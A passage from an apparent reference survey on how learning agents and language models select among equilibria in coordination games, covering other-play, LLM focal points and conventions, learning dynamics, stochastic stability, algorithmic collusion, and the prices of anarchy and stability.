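0.9*m*² + (1 − *m*)²/9.

The expected payoff under other-play is 0.11 if the players never pull the tenth lever (*m* = 0), 0.9 if they always pull it (*m* = 1), and below 0.9 for any *m* in between. Other-play therefore always pulls the tenth lever.

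Other-play still has to select an equilibrium. Against a partner who chooses among the nine equal levers at random, each of the nine has an expected payoff of 0.11 and the tenth has a payoff of zero, so choosing among the nine at random is also an equilibrium that ignores labels. Other-play excludes strategies that depend on labels, then uses payoff dominance to select among the remaining equilibria. An agent whose partner was trained by self-play should not use other-play in this game.

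Assuming that agents share no labels can lower their payoff if they do share some. Two agents that can both identify "the leftmost lever" might get 1 instead of 0.9. Hu and colleagues distinguish their problem from Schelling's because focal points usually depend on labels that mean something to both players. Evidence also suggests that people may not find the tenth lever obvious. Faillo and colleagues report that people are less likely to choose the collectively best solution if the other equilibria Pareto-dominate it, as the nine better levers do here.

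For larger games, Hu and colleagues relabel each agent's observations and actions at random during training. In the card game Hanabi, for example, the card colours are interchangeable, so they can be shuffled to prevent an agent from relying on a private code in which a hint about red means something different from a hint about blue. Agents trained this way scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. The method requires designers to know the game's symmetries in advance.

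### When other-play has several solutions

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method designers could agree on if their agents share no labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that this argument depends on other-play having only one solution. In their counterexample, the agents choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

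Without labels, the agents can only choose at random in the first round, so their expected reward for that round is 0. If they choose different levers, they must choose at random again. If they choose the same lever, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule guarantees a second match, and the two are equally good under the other-play objective.

| Rules after a first-round match | Expected total reward |
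|---|---|
| both repeat | 0.5 |
| both switch | 0.5 |
| one repeats, the other switches | −0.5 |

If each training run is equally likely to produce either rule, separately trained agents average 0, the same as if they had ignored the first round. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a problem like this may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored about 8 points lower with independently trained partners than with the partners they trained with.

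Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking function, which gives every other-play solution a score. The designers train several policies by other-play and keep the one with the highest score. To compute the scores, Treutlein and colleagues replace all labels with a standard form, then use a neural network with random weights to convert each possible course of play into a number. They prove that other-play with suitable tie-breaking is the best possible method for their formal version of the problem. In experiments with this game and one other, agents that each chose among up to 32 policies came close to the best possible reward when paired with separately trained partners.

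This works only if the designers use the same learning method, the same way of putting a problem into standard form and the same tie-breaking function, including the random seed that produces the network's weights. The seed has nothing to do with the rewards, but a different one could lead to switching instead of repeating. Similarly, the order in which programs are listed determines which equilibrium a limit-computable reflective oracle selects.

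Treutlein and colleagues find their solution unsatisfactory because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements. A natural preference for simple rules could justify repeating a successful choice, but one isn't always available. In their second game, only the first agent has an additional task in the last round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. Under other-play, this irrelevant difference determines which agent should switch levers after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random, but no tie-breaking function can select that policy because it isn't an other-play solution.

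They propose that designers should be able to share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. This fits the original aim better, but they acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Treating more policies as equivalent doesn't solve the problem either, since they show that the looser symmetries of Harsanyi and Selten's theory would rule out too much useful coordination.

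### Do language models find focal points?

Language models can read a game described in words, so they can use labels that other-play ignores. Ballestero and colleagues gave their twelve questions to 16 models in November 2025, asking each question 50 times under each set of instructions. Besides picking freely and trying to match their partner's answer, some subjects tried to give a different one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

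| Subjects | Picking freely | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Even different models matched each other more often than people did, but most of this advantage was present without any instruction to match. That instruction raised agreement by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of the same model and 16 for different models. The models' success therefore comes more from their similar habits than from better reasoning about a partner. The same similarity made them do worse when they needed to differ.

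However, the models did not always give their favourite answers when trying to match. When asked for a positive number, they gave 1 in 5.8 per cent of cases when picking freely and 78.8 per cent when trying to match. This suggests Schelling salience, since 1 is easy to single out as the first number on the list. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy or another person changed their written reasoning but had little effect on average agreement.

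Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people, since each group could have its own focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares models with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham who answered multiple-choice questions in an earlier experiment. When picking freely, models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match each other's answers, models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations, whereas models tended to choose options that were central in some way.

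Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. Asking for the most salient option had little effect, as did more reasoning. With more reasoning, one model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list.

The paper also pairs models with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Two players divide discs on a board, and both are penalized for each disc they disagree on. A natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player. With GPT-oss-120B, the larger of two models, the human side averaged 32.0 points and the model 28.5. With the smaller model, the model's average was almost the same, but the human side's fell to 18.8. The larger model missed fewer equilibria, so in this game it predicted people's choices fairly well.

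### Signals that each model finds natural

Naming the same city is easier than agreeing on what a signal means. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

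"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, and both would earn 10. If Alice thinks Bob will interpret her signal correctly with probability *c*, signalling is worth 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 20*c* − 10. Removing the wall is worth 5 for certain, so signalling is better only if *c* is above 3/4, the same threshold as for choosing Stag in the stag hunt. With no shared convention, *c* is 1/2 and Alice should remove the wall.

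Many of the models signalled anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that the choice of convention was arbitrary, then decided that the light "usually" stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought the light naturally meant a dog. Gemini always used the same convention, so it coordinated with itself. Several other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution.

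Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural convention could have used this to earn 10, but GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and otherwise switched the light on. The information made it more confident that its signals would be understood but did not make them any clearer. Copies can also have good reason to treat their own choice as evidence about each other's, as Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents do, but that helps here only if the model's choices in the two roles are compatible.

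Newer models are not consistently better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In a version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, 1.01, while a large red arrow pointed to another. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Each rule selects a single lever, so two programs that follow different rules never match. In another game, all the programs used alphabetical order as their convention and scored nearly perfectly, while methods that ignore labels settle for a safe option with a lower reward. But that rule would fail if one program read the game in English and the other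 in German, because *cat* comes before *dog* in English, while *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that designers give all their agents the same short text of coordination principles. Under their first version, an agent should avoid any signal that an equivalent convention could replace, and any division of roles that the players could reverse. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. The text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it helped much less when the models wrote programs. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have established a convention while playing.

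Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to share a general idea instead of a random seed, and such a text comes close to that. Agents that follow it avoid some arbitrary choices by giving up the rewards that depend on them, so they earn 5 instead of a possible 10.

### Conventions in populations of models

Models that interact repeatedly can create their own conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a *naming game* played by a population of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly paired copies each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw the results of its own last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. Three of the four models tested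 reached a shared convention by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer. Populations of 200 also reached consensus.

The payoffs are the same for every letter, so a process that didn't depend on the labels would select each one equally often. But some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The preferences of individual copies explain part of this. When the whole alphabet was available, most copies chose A from the start, and the population settled on A too. Some populations, however, favoured a letter even though individual copies showed no preference in their first move.

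Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the models respond to experience. In a game with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time at first, which is consistent with no preference. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a failure. Both letters were still about equally common in the second interaction. In the third, a copy that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all histories, M's share rose to 56 per cent. More copies then succeeded with M, which reinforced its lead. Testing the model alone, with no history, would not have revealed which convention the population would adopt.

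Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models might behave this way because they learned about such games from their training data. The original researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models, and that a model may recognize a game and still follow its instructions. The dispute matters more for whether the models would develop conventions in unfamiliar games than for equilibrium selection in the naming game, where the payoffs don't favour any letter on either account.

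Later work finds the same general pattern, but with large differences between models. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that populations of models reach consensus, but that the outcome depends on the underlying model in complicated ways. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models, and those that reached a convention did so 2 to 28 times faster than the standard mathematical model of the naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

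A large enough group of agents can also overturn an established convention by insisting on an alternative. In experiments with people, this *critical mass* was about 25 per cent of the population. In Ashery and colleagues' populations, it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had already adopted. In the benchmark of twelve models, the researchers could estimate a critical mass for seven. It was 20 per cent for two of them and at least 30 per cent for the other five, all outside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Two other models kept their convention however many agents opposed it in the tests.

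## Learning dynamics: how adaptation leads to one equilibrium

Populations of language models settle on a convention because each copy keeps adjusting to what the others have done. Game theorists study the same process in much simpler learners, for which they can calculate where each starting point leads.

### Basins of attraction

The *replicator equation*, a model from evolutionary biology, assumes that an action becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average payoff, at a rate equal to the difference. Suppose a share *x* of a large population chooses Stag and the members meet at random. Stag then earns 4*x* and Hare earns 3, and the share choosing Stag changes at the rate

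*x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3).

This is positive if *x* is above 3/4 and negative if it is below. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the process leads to it. Stag's basin therefore runs from 3/4 to 1 and Hare's from 0 to 3/4, so the population's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches. The mixed equilibrium is only the boundary between the basins, since the slightest disturbance moves the population away from it.

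The equation also applies to individual learners. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on game theory and reinforcement learning, cites a proof that a simple trial-and-error rule follows the equation more closely as the learning steps shrink. Two hunters may start with different probabilities of choosing Stag, *x* and *y*. The boundary between the basins is a curve through (3/4, 3/4) on which *x*³(1 − *x*) = *y*³(1 − *y*). Hunters who start at 90 and 60 per cent end up choosing Stag, but those who start at 90 and 50 per cent end up choosing Hare. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, only about 16 per cent of pairs reach Stag.

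Training the hunters once shows only one of the equilibria they could reach. For games like the stag hunt, where one player's choice of the higher action makes it more attractive to the others, Garrido-Merchán recommends two runs, one with everyone starting at the lowest action and one with everyone starting at the highest. Repeated best responses lead to the lowest equilibrium in the first run and the highest in the second. All other equilibria lie between these two.

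Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning. One standard way of doing this provably leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but Garrido-Merchán points out that it can still change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Opponent shaping

An agent can also move the boundary by accounting for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, and the LOLA algorithm was an early example.

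Suppose both hunters choose Stag with probability 0.6. The first hunter's expected payoff is 3 + *x*(4*y* − 3), so raising *x* changes this payoff at the rate 4*y* − 3 = −0.6, and an ordinary learner moves towards Hare. But suppose the hunter expects the partner to learn in the same way, changing *y* by *η*(4*x* − 3), where *η* is the size of the learning step. Raising *x* then also raises the partner's next *y*, by 4*η* per unit of *x*, and each unit of *y* is worth 4*x* to the first hunter. This adds 16*ηx* to the rate. With *η* = 0.1, the rate rises by 0.96 to 0.36, and the hunter moves towards Stag. If both hunters reason like this and start with equal probabilities, they reach Stag when they start above 54 per cent, instead of 75 per cent.

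Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study a method called Meta-MAPG, which looks several learning steps ahead. They split each agent's update into three parts:

- The *policy gradient* is the change that most increases the agent's own reward if the others' policies stay fixed.
- The *own-learning correction* accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its own later updates.
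- The *peer-learning correction* accounts for how the agent's current policy affects the others' later updates.

At a Nash equilibrium the own-learning correction is zero, but the peer-learning correction generally isn't. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expect the peer-learning correction to determine which equilibrium the agents reach. They prove that if this correction meets an *alignment condition*, it enlarges the region from which learning is certain to reach a target equilibrium. Roughly, the condition is that whenever the agents move slightly away from the target, the correction changes in a way that pushes them back. Formally, every eigenvalue of (*J* + *J*ᵀ)/2 must be negative, where *J* is the matrix of the correction's derivatives at the target.

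They then tested each part separately, with 100 random starting points per method. The table shows how often the agents learned to cooperate.

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

In the stag hunt, ordinary learners converged to Stag from 27.0 per cent of the 441 starting points on a grid. The correction raised that share to 42.6 per cent, and a stronger correction raised it to 62.8 per cent. Step size doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary learners taking equally large steps converged to Stag from only 27.2 per cent of the starting points.

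These results are good evidence that the peer-learning correction changes which equilibrium is selected in small games, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. Shcherbinin and colleagues checked whether the correction points towards Stag, which it mostly does, but this is different from the alignment condition, which they did not measure. In the two-hunter example above, the correction always points towards Stag and enlarges its basin, yet it fails the alignment condition because it grows as the hunters approach Stag.

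The evidence from neural networks is weak. In Overcooked, agents with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score over 25 runs, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary learners. But one run scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The other test environments showed no clear difference.

A correction that stays on may keep pushing the agents, so that they settle near an equilibrium instead of at one. To avoid this, Shcherbinin and colleagues phase it out once the agents have had time to enter the right basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, phasing it out made no measurable difference, with a success rate of 42.5 per cent compared with 41.25 per cent when the correction stayed on.

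Opponent shaping favours Stag because each hunter gains when the other chooses it. In the battle of the sexes, opponent shaping sharpens the conflict. If both players start by choosing A half the time and *η* is 0.1, the first player's push towards A grows from 0.5 to 0.65, and the second player's push towards B grows by the same amount.

### What general theorems guarantee

The general theorems about learning rules guarantee much less than convergence to a good equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

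An agent's *regret* is the extra payoff it would have earned by always playing the action that turned out best, given what the others did. A *no-regret* rule makes the average regret per round shrink to zero or below, whatever the opponents do. One such rule, multiplicative weights, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. If all players follow no-regret rules, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are distributions over joint actions in which no player would gain on average by always playing one fixed action instead.

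In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation, even after hearing it. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors always make the same choice as each other, and play each option a third of the time. Every round is a draw, and always playing rock would also average zero, so neither player has regret. But a player who switched to paper whenever about to play rock would gain a third of a point per round. Garrido-Merchán therefore rejects the common claim that agents trained against each other reach a correlated equilibrium. Reaching one requires a stronger learning rule, which also eliminates the gains from such switches.

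With only two actions, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because committing to Stag changes a hunter's behaviour only when the recommendation would have been Hare. No-regret hunters may therefore end at any of the stag hunt's infinitely many correlated equilibria. Hunters who always choose Hare have no regret, because Stag would have earned them nothing against a partner who chose Hare. Regret is calculated with the partner's past choices held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the partner would have learned to choose Stag too.

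A theorem that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 limits what learning can achieve even when there is nothing to select. It concerns *uncoupled* rules, in which each player uses their own payoffs and everyone's observed behaviour but not the others' payoffs. As Garrido-Merchán states it, no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game under the following conditions:

- The players adjust continuously, smoothly and without randomness.
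- The adjustment depends only on the current state of play, not on the date or on earlier play.
- The rule must work for a whole family of games that includes all small variations on some game.

The result holds even if every game in the family has a single equilibrium, so the obstacle is that no player knows enough to find that equilibrium. Rules that use memory and randomness can do better. Suppose each player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. In the stag hunt, these players are certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually, but are equally likely to reach either one.

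### Counting mistakes

Persistent randomness can select an equilibrium more systematically. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), players shift toward actions that currently do well, but occasionally switch at random. These random switches, called mutations, drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can last. Peyton Young independently reached a similar result the same year.

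In a group of ten hunters, each chooses the best response to the whole group's choices in the previous period, but with a small probability makes a mistake and does the opposite. Stag is the best response if more than three quarters of the group chose it. If all ten are choosing Stag, three mistakes in the same period are enough to make Hare the best response, but if all ten are choosing Hare, it takes eight to make Stag the best response. In larger groups, it takes mistakes by about a quarter of the population to leave Stag and about three quarters to leave Hare. The table shows how long the group stays at each equilibrium on average.

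| Hunters | Chance of a mistake | Periods before leaving Stag | Periods before leaving Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 87 | 620 million |
| 10 | 1% | 8,800 | 230 trillion |
| 50 | 5% | 1.3 million | 4 × 10³⁸ |

As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the group spends at Hare approaches 100 per cent, wherever the group started. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if its share of the time doesn't vanish in this limit. Here only Hare is stochastically stable. In symmetric two-action games, the stochastically stable equilibrium is generally the risk-dominant one, because it has the larger basin of attraction.

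The table also shows the main practical objection to the theory. Fifty hunters who start at Stag have a 93 per cent chance of still being there after 100,000 periods. The theory predicts where they will spend most of their time in the very long run, but over any period that matters to them, the equilibrium they play depends on where they started.

The wait is much shorter if the hunters respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the fifty hunters stand in a ring and each responds to the two beside them. If one neighbour chose Hare, Stag is worth only 2 on average, so the hunter chooses Hare too. Hare then spreads round the whole ring once two adjacent hunters choose it by mistake. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, this happens about every nine periods. How quickly mistakes select an equilibrium therefore depends heavily on who interacts with whom.

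### Why more data does not help

Garrido-Merchán works out the same effect for two learning agents. The agents use *log-linear learning*, in which one agent at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × payoff), given the other's current action. A higher *β* means less exploration. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0. The table shows the long-run share of time at each pure equilibrium, both for that version and for this reference's usual payoffs.

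| *β* | Both Stag (lone hunter gets 1) | Both Hare (lone hunter gets 1) | Both Stag (lone hunter gets 0) | Both Hare (lone hunter gets 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% | 20.3% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 1.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.0000002% | over 99.9999% |

The agents thus settle on the equilibrium worth 3, although both would prefer the one worth 4. These are the exact shares for agents with unlimited experience, so more data only brings the agents' record closer to them. Garrido-Merchán adds that a larger network or a better learning rate wouldn't help either. More data can even do harm. At *β* = 10, a pair that starts at Stag stays there for about 44,000 revisions on average, so a short training run would look successful, but a long one would end at Hare.

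Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners who keep exploring select the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes, and that only a deliberate selection device can change this. One such device is to start the agents with optimistic estimates of Stag's value. The calculation supports the conclusion for log-linear learning but doesn't extend to every way of exploring.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

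The argument from counting mistakes assumes that mistakes are about as likely at one equilibrium as at the other. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) questions this assumption. If mistakes represent experiments, players who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment, whereas players stuck at a worse equilibrium may do so in the hope of reaching the better one.

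Suppose the ten hunters make mistakes 10 per cent of the time when Hare is the best response, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when Stag is. Leaving Stag still takes three mistakes and leaving Hare eight, but eight simultaneous mistakes at Hare are now more likely than three at Stag, so the group spends about three quarters of its time at Stag.

For Stag to be selected in the limit, mistakes at Stag must become rare much faster than mistakes at Hare. In a large population, if the chance of a mistake is *ε* at Hare and *ε*ᵃ at Stag, the exponent *a* must exceed 3. In Bergin and Lipman's example, where the equilibria have payoffs of 8 and 6, *a* only has to exceed about 3/2. Making mistakes at the better equilibrium half or a tenth as likely would not change the limit in either game.

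Bergin and Lipman prove, much more generally, that for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any division of time between several equilibria, some choice of small mistake rates produces an outcome arbitrarily close to it. The selection therefore comes entirely from how the mistake rates vary, not from mistakes being rare. They argue that a modeller needs a theory of why mistakes happen before drawing conclusions from them, and they don't claim to know the right rates themselves.

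### Exploration that depends on payoffs

For artificial agents, the designer can simply choose when they explore. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, propose a rule that makes dissatisfied agents explore more:

1. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a nearly best response to it for a long block of rounds.
2. At the end of the block, the player may test the belief against what the others did. If the test rejects it, the player draws a new belief at random.
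3. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability *ξ*^*f*(*u*), where *ξ* is a small number, *u* is the player's expected payoff and *f* is an increasing function.

Yang and Wu prove that as *ξ* goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at the approximate Nash equilibria that maximize the lowest *f*(*u*) among the players. Their first example is the stag hunt with this reference's payoffs. If *f*(*u*) = *u* and *ξ* = 0.1, a hunter whose belief passes the test explores with probability 1 in 10,000 at Stag and 1 in 1,000 at Hare. As *ξ* shrinks, the ratio between these probabilities grows, and the hunters spend almost all their time at Stag.

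One explorer is enough to upset either equilibrium, so Hare's larger basin doesn't protect it here. The explorer may draw any belief, and if its new behaviour is unexpected, its partner's test fails and the partner draws a new belief too. Only the rate of exploration matters in the limit. Log-linear learners end up at Hare and Yang and Wu's learners end up at Stag, although both keep exploring forever.

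In the battle of the sexes, the rule excludes the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 2/3, and allows both pure ones, where the worse-off player gets 1. If the second player instead uses *f*(*u*) = *u* − 0.1, and so explores slightly more at any given payoff, the lowest value is 0.9 when both choose A and 1 when both choose B. The players then spend almost all their time at B, which the second player prefers, so that player benefits from being harder to satisfy.

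A designer who knows this has a reason to make an agent explore more readily. If the first player's designer responds with *f*(*u*) = *u* − 0.2, the lowest values become 0.9 at A and 0.8 at B, and the selection switches to A. Designers can therefore compete over the equilibrium through their choice of exploration rules. The selection also depends on the units of payoff. As with the egalitarian version of correlated Q-learning, doubling the first player's payoffs selects B, even if both players use *f*(*u*) = *u*.

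### Collusion between learning algorithms

The equilibrium that is best for the agents can be bad for everyone else. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported experiments in which Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

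In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) treat such outcomes as a case of equilibrium selection. They extend the hypothesis-testing rule to games with many periods, where players may observe each other's actions imperfectly. They then apply it to *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

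For example, suppose two firms produce whole units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18, 18 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 20, 15 |

Producing 4 each is the competitive equilibrium of a single period, while producing 3 each gives the highest total profit. If the firms meet repeatedly and remember the last two periods, they can sustain the higher profit. Each produces 3, but if either deviates, each produces 4 for two periods before going back to 3. A firm that deviates gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods. Deviating isn't worthwhile if a profit in the next period is worth at least 62 per cent as much as the same profit now.

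Collusion is possible when firms are patient, but producing 4 in every period is still an equilibrium. Wang and Wu's learning rule determines which equilibrium they reach. Firms explore more when they earn 16 by competing than when they earn 18 by colluding, so competition breaks down more often than collusion does, even though no firm aims to maximize joint profit.

Wang and Wu measure collusion by comparing the worst-off firm's average profit with two benchmarks. Their index is 0 at the lowest profit any firm makes in the competitive equilibrium and 1 at an equal share of the highest possible joint profit. In the example, an average profit of 17 would score 0.5. They prove three results for firms that share the same exploration function:

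- Longer memory never lowers the index, calculated from the profits the firms expect. Firms that remember more can ignore the extra information, so every equilibrium they had before is still available.
- If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, some settings of the learning rule make every stochastically stable outcome collusive.
- If the firms also have identical costs and a symmetric competitive equilibrium, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could get by all producing the same amount. In the example, that is the full monopoly profit.

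The second result also requires that some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the competitive equilibrium does. The theorem shows only that suitable settings exist, not that firms would choose them, although Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions.

The theorem doesn't directly explain Calvano and colleagues' experiments, because their programs set prices instead of quantities and Q-learning doesn't test beliefs about competitors. In both cases, though, temporary punishment makes high profits stable, and the learning process reaches a high-profit equilibrium even though a competitive one is also available. Wang and Wu cite later studies of how the results depend on what the firms can observe and how their algorithms are designed. One would expect such dependence if the learning rule is selecting among several equilibria.

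The rule also requires all the firms to keep their policies fixed during the same blocks of time, and to restart the market repeatedly with an empty history to collect enough data about its early periods. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the method needs this coordination and knowledge of the game, and that it becomes harder to compute as memory grows. Competing firms that design their algorithms separately would be unlikely to meet these requirements, so the theorem is better evidence about how an exploration rule can favour collusion than about how often collusion occurs in real markets.

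## Which results survive a change of equilibrium

Wang and Wu's theorem shows that some settings of a learning rule lead firms to collude, not that every learning rule does. The wording of a result can hide this kind of limitation. A statement that agents do well "in equilibrium" may make any of three claims:

- *Some* equilibrium is good.
- *Every* equilibrium is good.
- The equilibrium that a particular rule *selects* is good.

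If a good equilibrium of the stag hunt is one in which both hunters choose Stag, then a good equilibrium exists, but not every equilibrium is good. Payoff dominance selects the good equilibrium, but risk dominance does not. A designer who controls all the agents only needs a good equilibrium to exist, because the designer can install it. A designer who controls only one agent needs either every equilibrium to be good, or a selection rule that picks a good one and evidence that the other agents follow that rule.

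Readers can easily turn the first claim into the third without noticing. Tennenholtz showed that cooperation is possible in program equilibrium, but mutual defection is a program equilibrium too. Summarizing the result as "players cooperate in program equilibrium" leaves this out, and could lead readers to conclude that agents that can read each other's code will cooperate. "Bayesian players learn to cooperate" has the same fault, since in the grim trigger example they do so only if their priors are high enough.

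### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Two ratios measure how much depends on the choice of equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the highest total payoff the players could get with any strategies, divided by their total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* is the same highest total divided by their total payoff in the best equilibrium. *Competition and Recall in Selection Problems* (2021) uses these definitions, while *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026) uses costs instead of payoffs. The 2026 paper describes the price of stability as the loss when the solution must be an equilibrium but somebody can choose which one.

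| | Highest total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 | 4/3 | 3 | 9/4 | 1 |

In both games, some equilibrium is as good as any possible outcome, so the entire loss comes from playing a worse equilibrium. The second row also depends on counting the mixed equilibrium. If we count only pure equilibria, the price of anarchy in the battle of the sexes is 1.

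The gap between the best and worst equilibria can be much larger. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) studies people who want to express their own beliefs but also to agree with their neighbours. If everyone believes 0 and says so, nobody bears any cost. But everyone saying 1 is also an equilibrium in a large enough group where everybody is connected, because anyone who told the truth alone would disagree with all the others. The price of anarchy is therefore unbounded, while the price of stability is 2. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) considers agents that an operator has programmed to maximize given utility functions. These games always have an optimal equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve only half of the optimum.

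Both ratios depend on more than the players' incentives. If we subtract 3 from every payoff in the stag hunt, the best responses stay the same, but the hunters' total in the worst equilibrium falls to zero, so the price of anarchy becomes infinite. Adding 100 to every payoff instead lowers it to about 1.01. The ratios also don't reflect how the total is divided between the players, so they don't distinguish between the two pure equilibria of the battle of the sexes.

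### Mechanisms with a second equilibrium

*Mechanism design*, the study of how to choose a game's rules to produce a desired outcome, has its own terms for the first two claims. A mechanism *partially* (or weakly) implements a goal if some equilibrium achieves it, and *fully* implements it if equilibria exist and all of them achieve it. *Price & Choose* (2022) describes full implementation as producing a desirable outcome "regardless of equilibrium selection".

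*Market tallies* (2026) analyses a trading mechanism that can fall short of full implementation. Suppose the organizer of a market knows that two of four traders value a good highly and two don't, but not which are which. Each trader reports whether they value it highly, and the organizer cancels all trade unless exactly two say they do. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, because a trader who lies alone causes the organizer to cancel trade and gets nothing. But there is also an equilibrium in which all four claim to value the good highly. The organizer then cancels trade, and no trader can prevent this alone, because changing one report would still leave three such claims.

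Some bad equilibria are too implausible to worry about. In a game from *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021), each player chooses YES or NO and gets 1 for choosing YES if somebody else does too. Everyone choosing NO is an equilibrium, but an "unconvincing" one, since NO never earns anything. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) argues that guarding against every Nash equilibrium is unnecessarily pessimistic. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) requires every equilibrium to be good except those that players can't approach while choosing better actions at least as often as worse ones. This exception covers the equilibrium where everyone chooses NO, but not the one where both players choose Hare in the stag hunt, because Hare is the better action when the partner is likely to choose it.

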